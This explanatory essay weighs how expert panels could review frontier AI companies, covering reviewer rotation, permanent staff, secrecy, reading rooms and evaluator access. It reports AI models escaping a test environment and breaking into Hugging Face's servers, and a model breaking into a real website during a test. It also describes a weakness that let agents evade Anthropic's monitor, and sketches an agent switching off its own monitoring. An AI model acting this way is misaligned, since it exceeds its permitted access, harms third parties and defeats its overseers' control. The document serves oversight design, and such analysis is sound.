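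Rotation works best against a company that sets out to win over particular people. If the same three officials always reviewed it, the company would need to befriend two of them. With a pool of 60 experts and a random draw of three for each review, it wouldn't know whom to befriend. The table shows how often the company's friends would hold at least two of the three seats:

| Friends in the pool of 60 | Chance that they hold a majority |
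|---|---|
| 6 | 2% |
| 18 | 21% |
| 30 | 50% |

Choosing reviewers at random protects well against a company that has only a few friends in the field. It does much less if a third of the field depends on the company, and replacing the members every few years doesn't help, because the new ones come from the same field. Fast rotation didn't prevent favoritism on the Chinese panels that Hu and Huang studied.

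Rotating experts also bring current knowledge. AI changes so quickly that someone who left research four years ago may not understand how developers now train their models, while a working scientist has to keep up anyway. A professor with a secure job can also disagree with the agency in public or resign without much harm to their career, whereas officials who fear for their jobs may keep quiet.

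### The case for permanent staff

A government can demand far more of reviewers if it pays them a full salary. It can forbid them to own AI stock or to take consulting work or research money from developers, and ordinary federal ethics law, which doesn't bind most NIH reviewers, would apply. No reviewer's laboratory would depend on a company's credits. Recusals would be rare, so the same people could review every developer and notice when one company's tests were weaker than the others'.

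Permanent staff would also have time to check a company's claims. A visiting professor can read a company's risk assessment in a few weeks, but checking whether it is true may take months of running tests and questioning engineers. The embedded evaluators Amodei proposes would work close to full time. Most members of the EU panel get no fee for a given task, because the Commission pays only the rapporteur and the contributors whom the AI Office has asked for help, and members who have another full-time job can't also be embedded in a company.

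The best-known danger is the revolving door. Developers can pay much more than a government, and an official who hopes to join one in two years has the same conflict of interest as a professor who hopes to. But the government has more leverage over the official, because it can make a waiting period a condition of a well-paid job. It can also assign staff to review a different company before they get too comfortable with the current one. US law similarly requires the lead partner on a listed company's audit to hand over after five years.

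Permanent staff are also easier for a government to control. The officials who hire them can reassign them or cut their budget, and a hostile administration could fill the office with people who thought AI needed no oversight. Outside experts with fixed terms could at least say that this was happening.

NIH combines permanent scientific review officers with visiting scientists. An AI version might have salaried staff test the models all year and a rotating panel question their findings before the government acted on them. The panel would then rely mostly on what the staff chose to show it.

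## Could visiting academic reviewers be trusted with AI companies' secrets?

To judge an AI company's plan, a panel would have to see information that the company's rivals would pay for. NIH applicants also risk having their plans leak to rivals, but some of an AI company's secrets would help criminals and foreign governments too, so a leak could hurt people outside the company.

### What reviewers would need to see

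| Material | What reviewers could learn from it | Who else would want it |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model | How the model works inside, and what it can do without safeguards | Rivals, criminals and governments, who could run the model themselves |
| Use of an unreleased model | Whether it is dangerous or deceptive, while the company can still fix it | Rivals planning their own releases, and anyone hoping to misuse it |
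| Training methods and data | Whether training rewarded cheating or hiding things | Mostly rivals, including foreign ones |
| Results of dangerous-capability tests | How much the model helps with a weapon or a cyberattack | Criminals and terrorists, who would learn what to ask for |
| Monitoring and security systems | Whether the company would notice a model misbehaving | Hackers |

Reviewers wouldn't need all of this for every question. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) sorts the information that auditors use into four types and considers how withholding each would limit an audit. Structural information, roughly how the company is organized, is the easiest to share, because a leak would do little more than embarrass the company. Technical information carries the highest security risk, but without it an auditor can't vouch for the model itself.

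The company can't avoid the problem by giving reviewers only the finished model. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. According to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), tests of a final version couldn't have caught this kind of incident, which starts much earlier in development.

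### Why a leak could be worse than at NIH

A stolen grant idea loses much of its value once the scientist publishes, and some AI secrets also lose value over time. Rivals often work out a training method for themselves, and a company can fix a weakness in its monitoring after someone reveals it. But a company can't recall stolen weights, and a thief can copy them any number of times and train the safeguards out of them. NIH usually penalizes a careless reviewer by barring them from future panels, which would not remove the copies.

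AI companies' secrets may also attract thieves far more capable than a rival professor. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) warn in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* that attackers who break into an evaluator's remote connection might be able to copy model weights, remove safety controls or insert hidden backdoors. A university network is probably easier to attack than the company's own.

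Outside testers can do harm without leaking anything. OpenAI described a cybersecurity test in which a misconfigured environment left the models connected to the internet. One fictional target had the same name as a real website, and a model broke into the real one.

As a rough calculation, suppose nine reviewers each read the secrets of five companies three times a year, with a 1 in 1,000 chance of a leak each time. That makes 135 readings a year and about one leak every seven years. At the same rate, a single NIH meeting where 33 members each read 50 applications would produce one or two misused applications. NIH can survive that, but one stolen set of weights every seven years might be intolerable, so a panel shouldn't hold copies of weights. It rarely needs to, because reviewers can run their tests on the company's machines.

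### How well AI academics keep secrets

AI researchers publish mostly at conferences, whose organizers send unpublished papers to anonymous reviewers. The record there is mixed.

Many of the largest AI conferences run their reviewing on a website called OpenReview. In November 2025 a flaw in the site let people look up the names of anonymous authors, reviewers and the area chairs who supervise the reviewers. ICLR, one of these conferences, was in the middle of its review discussions. Its organizers restored the scores from before the discussions and gave the papers to new area chairs. One software bug had exposed everybody at once, without any reviewer breaking a promise. A single online system holding several AI companies' secrets would also be vulnerable to such a bug, and it would attract much more skilled attackers.

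Some conference reviewers have also broken the rules on purpose. In 2021 Michael Littman, a computer scientist at Brown University, described a ring of researchers who told one another which anonymous papers were theirs, then volunteered to review each other's papers and scored them generously. NIH panels have had similar problems with collusion.

Reviewers probably breach confidentiality most often by pasting papers into chatbots. Weixin Liang and colleagues at Stanford estimated in 2024 that chatbots had written or substantially changed between 6.5 and 16.9 percent of the text in reviews for several recent AI conferences. Some of those reviewers may only have used chatbots to polish their own prose. In 2026 the organizers of ICML, another large conference, hid instructions for chatbots in the submitted papers, where human readers wouldn't notice them. They caught about 500 reviewers using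 chatbots after agreeing not to, and rejected 497 papers connected with them.

This evidence is only partly relevant to a small panel. Conferences need many thousands of reviewers and often require authors to serve, whereas an AI panel could consist of nine carefully chosen people. Conference papers also usually become public within months, so a reviewer might paste one into a chatbot and still be careful with a company's secrets. But reviewers do this because they have too much to read in too little time, and that pressure would be stronger on an AI panel. Giving reviewers computers that can't reach a public chatbot would be safer than asking them to sign another promise.

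### What outside evaluators see now

METR carried out the first review from inside a frontier company in March 2026. According to Charnock and colleagues, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking parts of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents. One weakness was that changing a single setting made the system misclassify an agent's activity and become much less likely to monitor it. METR thought this would have been very hard to notice without specific knowledge of Anthropic's systems.

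The second review was harder. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face break-in. They couldn't question the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data, and there were so many records that they had to use AI agents for much of the analysis, which often made mistakes.

In September 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access." By mid-October Anthropic had given METR that level of access, according to *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026).

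OpenAI's version, which it announced on November 16, is narrower. It signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, the nonprofit laboratory Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies how models work internally. The terms differ:

- Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They will look for signs that models try to subvert their own safety controls or those of their successors.
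- METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results. It can sample versions of the model saved along the way and read the records of OpenAI's monitors.
- Transluce will spend six weeks checking OpenAI's tests for problems such as deception. It can use a handful of models, at least one of them internal-only, and read their unedited reasoning.

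Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce will, however, publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained that no evaluator can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four seem to be allowed to talk to employees (NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026)). Apollo's staff can talk freely only with people OpenAI has approved in advance. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to others, that no standards yet exist for this kind of work, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them.

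The UK government's AI Security Institute and its US counterpart have also tested OpenAI's models, under agreements that OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) calls voluntary. A government can hold its own employees to official secrecy laws, which would not automatically bind a visiting professor. But if an agreement is voluntary, a company that dislikes the testers can stop cooperating.

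### Who approves the text

Most evaluators can't publish whatever they like. OpenAI explained in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that outside testers sign nondisclosure agreements and that it reviews and approves their publications for confidentiality and accuracy. Under one contract that OpenAI excerpted, anything a tester produced by using an unreleased model was confidential, so a tester who found something alarming before the release needed OpenAI's written permission to publish it. The agreement's terms were also confidential, although OpenAI deserves some credit for releasing the excerpts.

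The 2026 pilots give evaluators more freedom. In the blog post *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Apollo's account of its terms. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but it can't ask for a removal just because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can tell readers how the cuts affect its conclusions. Apollo can't publish something an OpenAI employee said unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, but it can report that OpenAI declined to confirm it.

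Transluce has editorial control of its report and accepts no payment from OpenAI. But it can't publish any results about internal-only models, the models outsiders know least about.

These concessions may have taken some bargaining. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported in October that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, out of concern for trade secrets. Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026) reported that Anthropic acknowledged that it approves reports by new evaluators, and that OpenAI defended redactions as a way to protect confidential information.

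### Reading rooms

The simplest safer design is for reviewers to see the secret material at the company. The company sets up a locked room with its own computers, and reviewers leave their phones outside and take away only notes that someone has checked.

Other fields already give outsiders controlled access to confidential information, as Charnock and colleagues point out. In patent cases in one US federal court district, the other side's experts read source code on secured computers at a lawyer's office. They can't remove copies, and the lawyers log every inspection. When the European Central Bank inspects a bank, the bank must give the inspectors a lockable room and read-only access to the relevant systems.

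A reading room would prevent most careless leaks, such as those from a stolen laptop, a hacked university account or a paper pasted into a chatbot, but reviewers could still remember what they read.

The biggest drawback is that visiting reviewers would have little time. Nine professors who each came for a week would work 45 days in total, or about two months of one person's work. Apollo's six staff will put in up to 24 months of work at OpenAI, and they cover only part of what a full review would. Professors with classes to teach can't match that, so they would have to rely on summaries, which the company would probably write.

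Reviewers would also lose access to their own software. METR needed AI agents to get through the records of one incident. If reviewers can't bring in their own tools, the company has to supply the AI that helps them judge its models. The panel could ask to run a rival developer's model or an openly available one inside the room, but somebody would have to install and check it.

The company could also see which files reviewers opened. It needs that log to trace leaks, but it would also learn from it which problems the reviewers were pursuing, perhaps in time to prepare an explanation. A government agency could run the room and keep the log instead, but the company would then have to send its secrets off-site, where they could also be stolen.

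### A few cleared readers and a redacted report

Another option is for two or three people to read everything and write a full report, with a redacted version for the rest of the panel and the public. This reduces the number of possible leakers from nine to two or three.

Much depends on who decides what to remove from a report. Charnock and colleagues recommend giving the developer a narrow right to redact sensitive information, while the evaluators keep editorial control and disclose whether any redactions affect the conclusions. Someone independent also needs to read the full report. In the Transluce pilot, the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will do this, though the committee is part of OpenAI's governance as well as its overseer. A public panel could instead send the full report to a government agency.

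Even with careful redaction, most of the panel has to trust the members who have seen the full evidence. If only two of nine have seen it and they disagree, the other seven can't tell who is right. NIH panels also rely on their assigned reviewers, but any member without a conflict of interest can read the application and check their claims. The members cleared to read the evidence should therefore include people with different views of the company, and the panel should be able to have another member read it to settle a dispute.

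Background checks take time, and full US security clearances generally go only to citizens, which would exclude many academics in a field whose researchers come from all over the world. A lighter check by the agency would exclude fewer of them but would also detect fewer security risks.

Companies also worry that the full report could come out in court. Charnock and colleagues mention that a federal court made Capital One hand over a security consultant's report on its data breach. A law creating the panel could limit such demands, but that would make it harder for people harmed by a model to find out what the company knew.

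### Putting questions through permanent staff

Visiting reviewers might not need direct access to the companies' secrets. Salaried government staff could have that access, run the tests and answer the panel's questions. A reviewer might ask how often the model tried to disable its monitor, and receive the rate, the number of trials and a description of the method. The reviewer would learn little that a rival could use.

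This design is probably the safest for secrets, but it also makes the panel weakest, because reviewers only get answers to questions they think to ask. Hardly any outsider would have asked Anthropic whether changing one setting could hide an agent from its monitors. METR's employee found this problem by working with the system.

Investigations would also slow down. If each answer took two working days and each question depended on the last answer, ten questions would take four weeks. Someone working directly on the company's computers might finish in an afternoon. And the panel couldn't easily tell if the staff had run a test badly or described the result too favorably.

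The panel could reduce the last problem by occasionally sending a cleared member to repeat a randomly chosen staff test. The staff wouldn't know beforehand which test the member would repeat.

### Dividing the material

The panel could also split the secrets, so that one reviewer sees the training data, another the capability tests and a third the security arrangements. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) calls this audit compartmentalization and lists it as an existing way to protect sensitive information. A reviewer who leaks, or is recruited by a foreign government, can then give away only one part.

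Reviewers who each see only part of a system could miss the many dangers that lie in how the parts fit together. Suppose one reviewer learns that the company's monitor checks only activity labeled as coming from an AI agent, and another learns that agents can edit their own settings. Each fact sounds reasonable on its own. Only someone who knew both, and that the label was one of those settings, would see that an agent could switch off its own monitoring.

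The panel therefore needs at least one person who sees everything, and that person becomes the most valuable target. Splitting the material also requires more experts. If each of five parts needs two qualified readers, the review takes ten people, and AI may already be short of experts without conflicts of interest.

It makes more sense to divide secrets among reviewers when no one needs to see them all. The exact prompts that got a model to help with a weapon can stay with one or two biosecurity specialists, while the rest of the panel needs to know only how often the prompts worked and how much the model helped.

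### What reviewers can't forget

Under any of these designs, reviewers would still remember what they learned. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) warns that evaluators who work with several companies could unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. For example, a reviewer who has seen one company solve a problem may reveal the solution by asking the next company why it doesn't do the same.

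The usual remedy is a waiting period. US law bars certain senior bank examiners from taking paid work at a bank they supervised until a year after they leave the job. OpenAI's terms for its evaluators also cover cooling-off periods, according to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Charnock and colleagues argue that evaluators under strong enough restrictions might be less likely than employees to carry secrets to a competitor, since employees may be able to move straight to one. That's a good answer to companies that call outside review too risky, because they already trust thousands of people who could leave for a rival.

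Professors are a harder case than examiners because their job is to publish. A professor who reads about an unpublished training method and later has a similar idea can't prove that it was independent. The company might accuse them of theft, and a cautious professor might drop the project or refuse to join the panel. Full-time evaluators have less of this problem. A panel could protect professors by letting them deposit a dated description of their current research with the agency before they read any confidential material.

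### When secrecy silences reviewers

A company can use the same rules that protect its secrets to hide bad results. Charnock and colleagues note that an agreement could let a developer withdraw from an evaluation before the evaluators publish. That might persuade a reluctant company to take part, but the company could then withdraw as soon as it saw bad results.

Evaluators also depend on employees, who know where the problems are. "They tell you what you're missing," Von Arx told NPR. Employees who expect trouble for talking to outsiders will tell reviewers less, and the reviewers won't know what was left out.

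OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers around the end of September 2026 matters for outside review. Two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, and Korbak was also METR's technical contact. The third, Jasmine Wang, was a program manager on the safety team.

OpenAI called it a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information," according to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, via ABC News, 2026). OpenAI denied that the firings were about safety concerns or speaking out. It told *Fortune* that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but gave no details and didn't connect the firings to METR or the break-in (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety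 team members*).

The researchers give a different account. Korbak said OpenAI told him orally that it was firing him for the way he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. In a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, the three wrote that the company made up its policies for the investigation as it went along, and that Korbak tried to follow them as they stood at the time (Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*).

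Balesni had been working with people at other companies on commitments to keep models' reasoning readable. According to the letter, he removed sensitive details before sharing material, and understood that senior people at OpenAI supported the work. Wang had access to an executive's email for recruiting and had asked to have that access removed. She opened a sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes. All three denied leaking to the press about the monitoring of OpenAI's Astra model.

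The public evidence doesn't settle who is right. OpenAI may have evidence that it can't release without exposing more confidential information or breaching the three researchers' privacy. But it hasn't publicly said which rule each of them broke, so its remaining staff have to guess. Even if every dismissal was justified, an employee who sees a security guard walk METR's main contact out may hesitate to answer an evaluator's question.

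The researchers also feared that OpenAI would use the firings as a reason to stop working with METR or to restrict outside evaluators much more. OpenAI still works with METR, which is one of the four organizations in the November program. It is harder to judge whether the firings led to tighter restrictions, because the program gives evaluators less than Altman promised in September but more than most outsiders had before, and nobody has shown that the firings affected its terms.

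OpenAI couldn't fire a visiting professor, but it could sue one for breaking a nondisclosure agreement or refuse to let them back in. A professor with no legal department may keep quiet about a danger if they aren't sure whether a warning would break the agreement. If a government set up the panel, it could write the agreement itself and let reviewers report a serious danger to a named official without the company's permission. Employees who answered a reviewer's questions in good faith would need the same protection. They would also need written rules on what they may share before the review began.
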